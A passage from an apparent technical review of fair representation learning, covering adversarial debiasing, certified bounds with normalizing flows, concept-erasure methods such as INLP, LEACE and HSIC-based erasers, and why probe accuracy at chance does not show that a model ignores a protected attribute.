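To guarantee that every probe will fail, an engineer needs an upper bound on Δ. If she knew how common each value of H was among men and among women, she could work out the best possible adversary. This adversary predicts the sex for which each value is more common, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. With an ordinary encoder, these frequencies are too hard to compute because many inputs can produce the same H.

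A normalizing flow is a network that can run backwards, so that within one flow each H comes from exactly one input. Balunović and colleagues use one flow, f₀, for men and another, f₁, for women. If p_a is the density of the inputs in group *a*, meaning how common each input is, the density of H in that group is

p_a(f_a⁻¹(h)) × |det ∂f_a⁻¹(h)/∂h|

The first factor is the density of the original input, and the second corrects for how the flow stretches or squeezes the space. Training brings the two groups' densities together while keeping H useful for predicting the label. A flow discards no information, so it hides sex only because the same H could have come from a man through f₀ or a woman through f₁.

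For categorical data, such as their version of Adult, sorting finds the closest match. Suppose there are three kinds of record, A, B and C, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 20%, 40% and 40% of the women. The best adversary guesses "man" for A and "woman" otherwise, with a balanced accuracy of 65%. Sorting gives the most common kind in each group the same code, the second most common kind the next code, and so on. The three codes then cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the men and 40%, 40% and 20% of the women, so Δ is 0.1 and no adversary can exceed 55% balanced accuracy.

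Women with record B now share a code with men with record A, so any decision based on the code must treat them alike, even if one group repays loans and the other does not. To limit this drawback, Balunović and colleagues can match records only within the same predicted label, and they mix the two kinds of matching to trade fairness against accuracy.

On Adult, their method's accuracy was less than two points below that of the adversarial methods. The bound of 61.1% means no decision rule that uses only H can select men and women at rates more than 22 points apart. This limit is much lower than 70 points, but it still allows some dependence on sex. On crime data from American communities, where race and the label were strongly related, reducing Δ from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%.

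The guarantee also depends on estimates of how common each input is in each group. If each group's estimate is within ε/2 of the truth, the true Δ can exceed the calculated Δ by at most ε, but usually nobody can calculate ε. Balunović and colleagues dropped some columns to make the estimation easier, and in their tests the probes stayed within the bounds.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) gives further evidence that a representation can withstand several kinds of probe. It tested a representation of the Adult dataset trained to be independent of the protected attribute, using logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks with up to two hidden layers. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. All the probes scored between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.93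 when the representation was trained in the ordinary way.

### Gender in word embeddings

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found a similar problem with two methods for debiasing word embeddings that do not use an adversary. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. One measure of a word's gender bias is its position along the direction from "she" to "he". Both methods target this direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues remove it from words that should be neutral. Zhao and colleagues train new embeddings that concentrate gender in one number, which users can then leave out.

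Gonen and Goldberg used an algorithm to sort the 1,000 words that were most biased before debiasing into two clusters, without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy after the first debiasing method and 85.6% after the second. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9% of them after the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with over 98% before debiasing.

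A new probe can recover gender because the methods change a word's relation to "he" and "she" but leave most of its other relations intact. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV classifier could still learn to prefer words that men tend to use.

Zhang and colleagues had also applied their adversarial method to word embeddings, using the same gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg expected it to fail in the same way but did not test it. Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested an adapted version that retrained the embeddings. Clustering matched the original bias with 66% accuracy, compared with 88.9% after Bolukbasi and colleagues' method and 99.4% with no debiasing. This suggests that the adversary removed more than the gender direction. But the embeddings covered only 1,312 words from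 a single book, and Kenna did not train a new classifier, which might have recovered more of the bias than clustering did.

### Recent results and better adversaries

More recent studies also find that leakage usually falls without disappearing. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding their sex, the tissue, the laboratory platform and the source dataset. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. A logistic regression probe still recovered considerable information about these attributes. The probe's balanced accuracy mostly fell as they increased the adversary's weight, but not steadily. Logistic regression is much simpler than their adversary, so the probe did not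 succeed by being more powerful.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested adversarial training on a language model that summarises health records. Training against a two-layer adversary modestly reduced a logistic probe's accuracy in predicting patients' recorded gender, from 76.9% to 70.0%, and barely changed the quality of the summaries.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) tried to improve the adversary in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*. They argue that several adversaries with the same design tend to learn the same clues, even from different random starting weights, so they penalize overlap between the adversaries' internal representations. This pushes each adversary to detect different signs of the attribute. They tested the method on tweets labeled for race and sentiment, using training data in which sentiment was strongly related to race and test data in which it was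 not.

| Training | Accuracy on sentiment | Gap between races in recognising happy tweets | Race, probe on the output | Race, probe on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 71.6% | 31.8 points | 70.1% | 85.6% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 points | 61.5% | 84.3% |
| Several adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 points | 63.2% | 85.3% |
| Several diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 points | 61.1% | 84.5% |

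Accuracy rose because the link between race and sentiment in the training data was misleading on the test data. Diverse adversaries also made the results more consistent from run to run and further narrowed the gap between the races. But they barely reduced leakage. The probe on the model's output was about as accurate as with one adversary, and a linear probe on H still identified race 84.5% of the time.

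Han and colleagues partly blame their encoder. Most of it was DeepMoji, a network that other researchers had trained on more than a billion tweets to predict emoji. Its weights stayed fixed, and only two later layers were trained against the adversaries. Elazar and Goldberg had already recovered race from DeepMoji with 84.7% accuracy. Han and colleagues conclude that developers must train the whole encoder against the adversary to have any chance of removing the attribute. Even so, the gap between the races shrank by almost three quarters, although a probe could still recover race from H nearly as well as before. A probe's success therefore does not show how much the predictor relies on the attribute.

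## Erasure methods that replace the trained adversary with a guarantee

### Erasing from a finished representation

Elazar and Goldberg's probes succeeded partly because the encoder kept changing during training and the adversary did not adapt fast enough. An eraser avoids this problem. The engineer trains the encoder as usual, freezes it, and then fits the eraser, a function r that alters each representation h to hide the protected attribute. The engineer then trains the predictor on r(h).

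*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to prefer erasure methods over adversarial training, which needs a prediction task to balance the adversary. Many people download general-purpose representations, such as word embeddings, and want them cleaned before anyone has chosen a task.

Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe to predict the attribute from a weighted sum of the numbers in h. It then subtracts from every h the part that lies along the probe's weights, which makes this probe's sum zero for everyone. INLP trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no new probe predicts the attribute better than guessing.

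Suppose a representation holds two numbers, each averaging 0 overall. Men average 1 higher than women on the first number, and the sexes have the same average on the second. The first number has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the best linear probe subtracts the second number from the first. INLP removes that difference by replacing each number with the average of the two, so (3, 1) becomes (2, 2). Men still average 0.5 higher on each number, so another round moves everybody to (0, 0), which also erases the second number even though it carried no information about sex on its own.

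Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate the embeddings of male-biased and female-biased words. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. INLP guarantees only that the probes it trained no longer work, on both old and new records. The engineer has to test whether any other linear probe still works.

R-LACE, from Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, replaces the rounds with a single contest:

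min_θ max_P Σ ℓ(z, θᵀPh)

R-LACE trains a linear probe θ to lower the loss ℓ on the attribute z, and a projection P, which may delete only a fixed number of dimensions, to raise it. The set of such projections is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. As Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes the averages, then converts the result to a true projection. This is still adversarial training, but the encoder is frozen and both sides are linear. The engineer still needs new probes to check that the search has worked.

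Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They deleted the direction that joins the groups' average representations. This single projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less.

### Why equal averages defeat linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. They call a representation linearly guarded if no linear probe, under any convex loss, does better than a constant guess of the protected attribute. Their theorem is that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same average representation:

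E[H | Z = z] = E[H] for every group z

Suppose the groups' averages are equal. A linear probe's average score for a group is the score it would give the group's average member. Under a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. The probe therefore does no better than it would if every person were replaced by their group's average member, and because the averages are equal, this is no better than giving everyone the same score.

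If the averages differ, an engineer can improve on the best constant guess by adding a small weight along the difference, which lowers the cross-entropy. An equivalent statement of the theorem is that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when every number in it has zero covariance with the protected attribute.

### The LEACE formula

Many functions make the averages equal, including one that sends everybody to the same point. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine function (a linear function plus a constant) that does so while minimising the mean squared distance between the old and new representations, E‖r(H) − H‖². The formula is

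r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average, and W is a "whitening" matrix that rescales the data to have variance 1 in every direction. P picks out the part of the rescaled data that covaries with the protected attribute, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and LEACE subtracts the result from h. With two groups, P picks out a single direction.

In the example with two numbers, LEACE keeps the second number and replaces the first with its best linear estimate from the second, which here equals the second number. So (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), whereas deleting the first number gives (0, 1). Both methods equalise the averages, but the mean squared distance from the original data is 1 for LEACE and 2 for deletion. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same function is best under every measure of distance that comes from an inner product, so the engineer does not have to decide which dimensions matter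 most.

Changing records less helps when an already trained network has to process the result. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas it rose to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that also achieves linear guardedness.

The LEACE paper also tests the method on BERT, an older language model, using representations of the short biographies in Bias in Bios, which are labelled with gender and profession. LEACE reduced the accuracy of logistic probes for gender to chance, while accuracy on profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. R-LACE came close to the same result but took about 100 times as long.

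The guarantee covers all linear probes, but only on the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the engineer estimates the averages and covariances from a sample, so the groups' averages may still differ slightly in new data. They also propose a version that equalises the groups' averages among people with the same task label. Unlike normalizing flows, LEACE does not require a bank to know a new applicant's sex.

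### What equal averages leave behind

An example with a single feature shows the limit. Half of group A has the value −1 and half has +1, while half of group B has −3 and half has +3. Both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, and a fitted logistic probe gives everyone the same probability of belonging to B. But checking whether the absolute value is above 2 identifies everyone's group correctly.

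Even a straight cut-off reveals some information about group membership. If the groups are equally large, guessing "B" for everyone above 2 and "A" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns convex losses and accuracy is not a convex loss. A lender that approved everyone above 2 would approve half of group B and nobody in group A. Linear guardedness makes the groups' average scores equal but does not ensure demographic parity once someone turns the scores into decisions.

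An engineer could add the square of the feature to the representation. The square is 1 for everyone in A and 9 for everyone in B, so a linear eraser would detect the difference. Kernel methods extend this to a very large set of derived features. But Belrose and colleagues note that an eraser fitted with one set often fails against probes that use another. They conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without destroying useful information, unless the engineer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and finding it would require breaking the encryption.

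### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

Later erasure methods are designed to work against all probes by minimising a broader measure of dependence. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) sums the squared covariances between functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. Ordinary covariance uses only the raw values, so it misses the difference between A and B above, but HSIC also includes curved functions such as the square. With a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero exactly when the representation and the attribute are independent.

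Nobody has to list the functions. For n people, the usual estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KCLC)

K holds similarity scores for every pair of representations, L holds them for every pair of attributes, and C subtracts the averages. HSIC is therefore large when people with similar representations tend to belong to the same group.

In the example with one feature, we can measure the similarity of two people's positions with a Gaussian curve, which is 1 for identical positions and falls to 0.61 at a distance of 2. Two people drawn at random from the same group then have an average similarity of 0.65, and two people from different groups have 0.37. If L is 1 for a shared group and 0 otherwise, HSIC is 0.07. If position and group were independent, the two averages would be equal and HSIC would be zero.

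HSIC replaces the adversary and needs no training, so it cannot lag behind the encoder. It can still miss some dependence, because engineers estimate it from a sample and because a dependence that appears only in very rapidly varying functions adds little to the total.

### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses HSIC in an eraser that repeats two steps.

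1. A small network learns to transform the representation. Its loss rises with the HSIC between its output and the protected attribute, and falls with the HSIC between its output and the things worth keeping, which are the original representation, the output of the previous round and, if available, the task labels.
2. Obliviator then looks for functions of the new representation that covary strongly with the things worth keeping and have zero covariance with the protected attribute. Standard matrix algebra solves this step directly, and the values of those functions become the input to the next round.

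The second step makes useful information easier for the next network to find. Without this step, training stalled before the attribute was gone. In one such trial with a larger network, the neural-network probes fell to chance, but a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, still reached about 80%.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios, where the protected attribute was gender, and on the two tweet tasks that Elazar and Goldberg had used, where it was race. They took representations from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each result, they trained ten nonlinear probes (seven support vector machines and three neural networks) and reported the highest accuracy.

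Obliviator brought these probes close to chance on all three datasets. With BERT fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method left them 12 points above chance on mention prediction, 13 on sentiment and 14 on the biographies. The earlier methods included INLP and a modern form of adversarial training.

How much task accuracy fell depended heavily on how race and sentiment were related in the sample. In one experiment on tweets, Akbari and colleagues erased race until probes predicted it correctly 55% of the time. When race and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy on sentiment fell from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

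They attribute this to skewed samples, which bias the estimate of HSIC. But even with a perfect estimate, some loss of accuracy on such a sample is unavoidable. If happy and sad tweets are equally common in the sample, Zhao and Gordon's bound limits accuracy to 70% for any representation independent of race.

Erasing gender reduced accuracy on profession less for stronger language models. When Obliviator had access to profession labels, it removed gender from DeepSeek's representations with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss depends partly on how a particular model has mixed gender with profession, not just on how the two are related in the world.

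Obliviator offers no guarantee for a trained eraser, either on the sample used to fit it or on new data. If HSIC were exactly zero, no probe could recover the erased attribute, but the training only approximates HSIC and may stop short of the minimum. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear counterpart to LEACE's proof remains an open problem.

### Density matching

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to make the whole distribution of representations the same in each group. They minimise the maximum mean discrepancy. For two groups, this is the average similarity within one group plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them, which gives 0.80 + 0.51 − 0.74 = 0.57 in the one-feature example. The two-group discrepancy is proportional to HSIC, so the method differs from Obliviator mainly in what the eraser may do.

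Their eraser, LEOPARD, can only delete dimensions. This keeps it simple and ensures that nobody can reverse the erasure, but it can also remove information that could safely be kept. In the one-feature example, it would have to delete the only feature. A nonlinear eraser could keep the feature's sign, which is positive for half of each group and therefore reveals nothing about group membership.

LEOPARD alone had difficulty removing strong linear signals, and Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by first applying a form of LEACE. On Bias in Bios, with 150 dimensions kept, probes predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, compared with about 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, left gender slightly easier to predict and lowered accuracy on profession further, to 55.6% and 51.4%.

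On tweets, LEOPARD did worse than both other methods. Probes recovered race with 57.2% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for the others, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 73.9%. The probe results are averages over five runs, a less strict test than Akbari and colleagues' best of ten.

If the discrepancy were exactly zero for the whole population, no probe of any kind could succeed. But as with Obliviator, training only reduces an estimate of the discrepancy, so the evidence that LEOPARD works on new data comes from probes.

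### The nonlinear eraser of October 2026

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, keep HSIC for removing the attribute but change how the eraser preserves everything else. An encoder turns the original representation x into an erased one, e(x). A decoder then tries to rebuild x from e(x) and the person's protected attribute c. Training minimises

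‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ HSIC(e(x), c)

averaged over the data. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the encoder does not need to keep it, but it does need to keep everything else.

In the one-feature example, the encoder can keep only the sign. When the sign is positive, the decoder returns +3 for a person in group B and +1 for a person in group A. Reconstruction is perfect, and the sign is independent of the group. Simai and colleagues prove that an eraser that meets both conditions across the whole population prevents every probe from recovering the attribute, and that no other function of x that is independent of the attribute retains more information about x.

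The proof assumes that x comes from the attribute and another factor independent of it, and that both can be recovered from x. The proof describes an ideal eraser but does not show that training will find one. The practical evidence comes from comparisons on Bias in Bios, where always guessing the same gender is right 53.7% of the time. The table gives approximate accuracies, and the range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels.

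| Language model | Gender after erasure | Profession, October 2026 eraser | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The new eraser kept more information about profession in every case, although it did not use profession labels. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse. Gender could also still be predicted well above chance on LLaMA.

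They then tested directly for independence on new data. In the tweets labelled for mentions, they found no significant dependence between race and the erased representation in any of 20 separate samples of 1,000. With samples of 5,000, they found significant dependence in 13 of 20, and on the sentiment tweets in 10 of 20. Some information about race therefore remained, but much less than in the original BERT representations, where every test detected it. On the mention data, a nearest-neighbour probe identified race 57.3% of the time and a neural network 52.9%.

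Simai and colleagues also tested erasure when the information worth keeping is related to the attribute. In simulated data, they gradually strengthened the link between the attribute and one of three useful quantities. Probes for the attribute did no better than chance throughout, and the two unrelated quantities survived almost intact, but the eraser discarded more and more of the related one. Similarly, if training colleges had excluded women in the hiring example, an eraser that hid sex completely would have to discard some of the information about who was qualified.

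## What a probe at chance level does and does not show

Most of the studies described so far judge a debiasing method by how well a probe predicts the protected attribute from the finished representation. This measure addresses only whether the representation encodes the attribute. Readers tend to take it as also showing whether the model uses the attribute and whether the representation reveals more about it than the task label already does. Even on encoding, a low score is ambiguous. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be absent, or the probe may be too weak to find it.

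### Encoding and use

A model can encode a property that does not help with its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, yet probes predicted the tense of other sentences from the models' representations with 78–83% accuracy. The probes did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with.

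The same gap appears in medical models. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the linear trace of one patient characteristic at a time and measured how much worse a linear classifier became at detecting ten findings, such as pneumonia. All scores are AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe identified sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered the detection score by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to identify, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the detection score by 0.018. The test covers only linear use. After the removal, a neural network could still identify sex with an AUROC of 0.97, and a nonlinear classifier might have used what remained.

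A weak probe result also does not show that a representation has no influence on the prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. Replacing certain middle-layer representations flipped the models' answers, although probes recovered little about the count from those representations.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether models use the information they encode. They trained X-ray models to detect fluid around the lungs, with an extra output that predicted the patient's age. They scaled or reversed the gradient from that output to make the models encode age more or less strongly, then checked whether unfairness between ages changed too. When older patients in the training data were much more likely to have the condition, models that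 encoded age more weakly were fairer. When the data were balanced by age, the strength of the encoding made no significant difference to fairness.

Models trained on the two datasets could encode age equally well and still differ greatly in fairness. Among those that predicted age to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data, and by 47% after training on the skewed data. In a separate model that recognised acne, performance was much worse for older patients, but changing how strongly the model encoded age did not systematically change that gap, so using an adversary to remove age would have been the wrong remedy.

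### Why a probe picks up other features

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe is a poor proxy for the attribute even under ideal conditions. They assume a representation in which the features caused by the attribute are separate from the features relevant to the task and predict the attribute perfectly. They prove that a probe may still use the task features, even though doing so cannot improve its accuracy.

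The reason is the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest case. A small example with four equally common kinds of applicant shows how this works.

| Applicant | Qualification number, q | Sex number, s | q + 2s | 2q + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified man | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unqualified woman | −1 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
| Qualified woman | 3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Unqualified man | −3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

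A probe for sex could rely on s alone, which is positive for every man and negative for every woman. The nearest applicants would then be 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that uses q + 2s is equally accurate and increases that distance to 3/√5, or about 1.34. Training that maximises the margin therefore gives weight to qualification, because the two applicants closest to the boundary happen to be a qualified man and an unqualified woman. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if it trains for long enough.

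INLP, which repeatedly deletes the direction a probe finds, would remove the wrong direction here. It would delete q + 2s and leave 2q − s, which mixes qualification with sex. Kumar and colleagues ran INLP on classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute, so it should have left them unchanged. But when the attribute and the task label were related, INLP reduced accuracy to chance on a language task and to below 60% on two sets of tweets.

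This also undermines a common way of testing whether a model uses an attribute, which is to erase the attribute and see whether the model gets worse. If the eraser also removes task features, a model that never used the attribute will still get worse. This problem affects Kim and colleagues' finding about sex less, because erasing sex reduced performance by almost nothing. The larger drop from erasing heart failure is harder to interpret, and they do not claim that it shows causation.

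### A representation that uses the attribute and passes the test

In their main theorem about adversarial training, Kumar and colleagues compare an encoder that passes on only task features with one that also passes on the attribute. They prove that, under their assumptions, there is an encoder of the second kind for which the adversary is exactly as accurate as it is for the first. The task classifier has a wider margin with the encoder that uses the attribute, and under some further conditions that encoder also scores better on the full adversarial objective.

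In the table, the clean encoder outputs q, the qualification number. A task classifier that accepts everyone above zero makes no mistakes, and an adversary that must also divide people at zero predicts sex correctly half the time. The other encoder outputs 2q + s, where s is the sex number. The classifier still makes no mistakes and the adversary is still at 50%, but the task margin grows from 1 to 1.34. If a new man (s = 1) and a new woman (s = −1) both have q = 0.4, the clean model accepts both. The other model gives him 1.8 and her −0.2, so it accepts him and rejects her.

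A stronger probe would not help here. Among the four original kinds of applicant, the scores 3 and −3 are equally common for men and women, so no probe can guess sex from 2q + s better than chance. The clean encoder's output takes four values, each belonging to only one sex, so a flexible probe could identify everyone's sex. An auditor who chose the encoder with the lower probe accuracy would therefore pick the one that uses sex. The toy model of Zhang and colleagues has the same property.

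The proof assumes that the basic encoder is frozen, that its features are already separated, that everything trained on top is linear, and that training maximises the margin. It shows that a bad solution exists and can be preferable, but not that training will find it in a realistic network. For that, Kumar and colleagues rely on experiments without these assumptions.

### The spuriousness score

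To measure use without access to the attribute's own features, Kumar and colleagues look at people who go against the correlation in the data. If a firm hired mostly men, these are the women it hired and the men it rejected. A model that relies on sex will do badly on them. The spuriousness score compares its accuracy on these people with that of a clean model:

ψ = | 1 − (accuracy of the tested model) / (accuracy of a clean model) |

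If the clean model gets 80% of them right and the tested model gets 60%, the score is 0.25. To get a clean model, the engineer follows Ravichander and colleagues and trains only on the records of one sex, so that sex cannot help to predict the label. On artificial sentences, Kumar and colleagues could change the attribute directly and measure how the prediction changed. The score agreed closely with this direct test (correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 at two levels of label noise).

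They then applied adversarial training with gradient reversal to four datasets. In one, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the unwanted attribute was the presence of negations such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. Adversarial training lowered the spuriousness score on this dataset, but the score stayed well above zero. On tweets labelled for gender or race, the score was not significantly lower than after ordinary training. None of the adversary strengths they tried brought the score to zero.

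They also took clean classifiers, trained on data where the attribute and the label were unrelated, and continued with adversarial training on data where the two were related. The classifiers began to use the attribute. In the contradiction task, the adversary may merely have failed to prevent this, because ordinary training on such data also produces a classifier that uses negations. The artificial sentences are a better test. With some noise in the labels, ordinary training gave a spuriousness score of zero and adversarial training did not. Without noise, both scored zero. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, also reduced the harm.

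Kumar and colleagues use these results to correct Elazar and Goldberg, who counted adversarial removal as a failure whenever a new probe could still recover the attribute. A classifier may not use every feature present in its representation, so leakage alone does not prove that predictions depend on race. Elazar and Goldberg still showed that the representation encoded race. The task label gave no information about race in their balanced tweets, so the leakage had to come from something else in the representation.

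On unbalanced data, the label itself leaks information about the attribute. If the two agree for 80% of people, a representation that predicts the label perfectly lets a probe guess the attribute with 80% accuracy, even if the representation contains no other information about the attribute. In the contradiction experiments, the probe's accuracy after adversarial training stopped at about this level. A representation with no other information about the attribute would produce this result, but an encoder that still uses the attribute can produce it too.

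### What the label already reveals

In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) call the information that the task label gives about other attributes "fundamental leakage", because any representation that is useful for the task must reveal it. They also prove that if the input doesn't fully determine the label, a useful representation leaks more than this about at least one other attribute.

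He and colleagues apply the distinction to a single attribute. They separate imputation, which is inference about Z from the label Y alone, from conditional leakage, which is whatever the representation H adds once Y is known. With a yes-or-no label and two groups, the best AUROC from the label alone is

½ + ½ |P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)|

In the hiring records with positive labels for 50% of men and 30% of women, this ceiling is 0.6. A probe can score higher only if there is conditional leakage. A lower score does not rule out this leakage, because a probe can guess sex poorly across the whole population and still guess it well among people with the same label.

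Removing both kinds of information is impossible if the representation is to stay useful. Suppose a linear score computed from H averages 1 for people the firm hired and 0 for people it rejected, whatever their sex. It then averages 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women. Linear guardedness, the guarantee that LEACE provides, requires these averages to be equal. In general the two group averages differ by

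(base rate of men − base rate of women) × (average score of the hired − average score of the rejected)

If the base rates differ, this is zero only when the score no longer separates hired from rejected people. So when the label and the attribute are related, a representation that keeps any linear signal for the task cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each label. He and colleagues prove the same for full independence, so the conflict would remain even with a perfect nonlinear eraser.

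A guarded representation that keeps its task signal has to give men and women with the same label different average values. In the example, it could average 1 for hired men and 0 for rejected men, but 1.2 for hired women and 0.2 for rejected women. Both sexes then average 0.5 overall, so a linear probe for sex on the whole group is at chance. Anyone who knows the hiring decisions can still use the difference of 0.2 to help guess sex, with higher values now indicating women instead of men.

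Conditional leakage can exist even when the label and the attribute are unrelated. Let the label Y and the attribute Z be separate fair coin tosses, and let H = Y XOR Z, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. H alone gives no information about Z, but someone who also knows Y can always work out Z. For example, if H and Y are both 1, Z must be 0. H alone is also useless for predicting Y, so it would have no practical use as a representation, but it shows that even the best possible probe can be at chance on a representation that completely reveals the attribute to anyone who knows the labels.

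### Results on X-rays and faces

He and colleagues propose a different target, task-conditional LEACE. It removes the directions in which the groups' average representations differ among people with the same label, and leaves the difference that comes from the label itself. With a yes-or-no label, it removes at most two directions. The engineer needs both Y and Z to fit the eraser, but neither to apply it to a new person.

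They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.886. The table shows their main model's results on new patients.

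| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, probe without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, probe within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the representation passed two common audits. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as LEACE guarantees by construction. On new patients, the best probe without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. Yet among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771. The overall probe also makes task-conditional LEACE look leakier than LEACE, although the two leak equally within diagnoses.

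LEACE lowered the linear classifier's performance by 0.176, and nearly three quarters of that loss came from comparing patients with a tube to patients without one. Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated became harder to detect than untreated ones. Task-conditional LEACE avoided about three quarters of the total loss. Another published method, which subtracts the part of the representation that a regression on the attribute predicts, increased the leakage within diagnoses. A neural-network probe scored 0.944 after this method was applied, compared with 0.877 before any erasure.

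Most of the leakage that remained after LEACE was nonlinear, which LEACE is not designed to remove. To isolate the conflict in the proof, He and colleagues fitted each eraser on the same images that would be released. A linear probe given the diagnosis then scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional version. The effect the proof predicts is therefore real but small here. The evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and only 34 images per test round showed a tube but no collapsed lung.

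A broader test used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. After LEACE, a linear probe on new faces scored 0.54–0.55, but probes within each label scored between 0.86 and 0.90. LEACE left 91–97% of the original conditional leakage. Task-conditional LEACE clearly helped linear classifiers only in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, where it cut the loss on comparisons between groups by about two thirds. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

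### The link to demographic parity and equalised odds

These two targets correspond to demographic parity and equalised odds, applied to the representation instead of the decision. Training a single adversary on everyone targets demographic parity. For equalised odds, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, train one adversary on people with positive labels and another on people with negative labels. If neither adversary can find any difference between the groups, every classifier that uses only H as input satisfies equalised odds. The classifier's selection rates can still differ between the groups, but by no more than the difference in base rates, which is 20 percentage points in the hiring example.

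A low probe score over the whole population is thus evidence about demographic parity, while low scores within each label are evidence about equalised odds, so neither result can replace the other.

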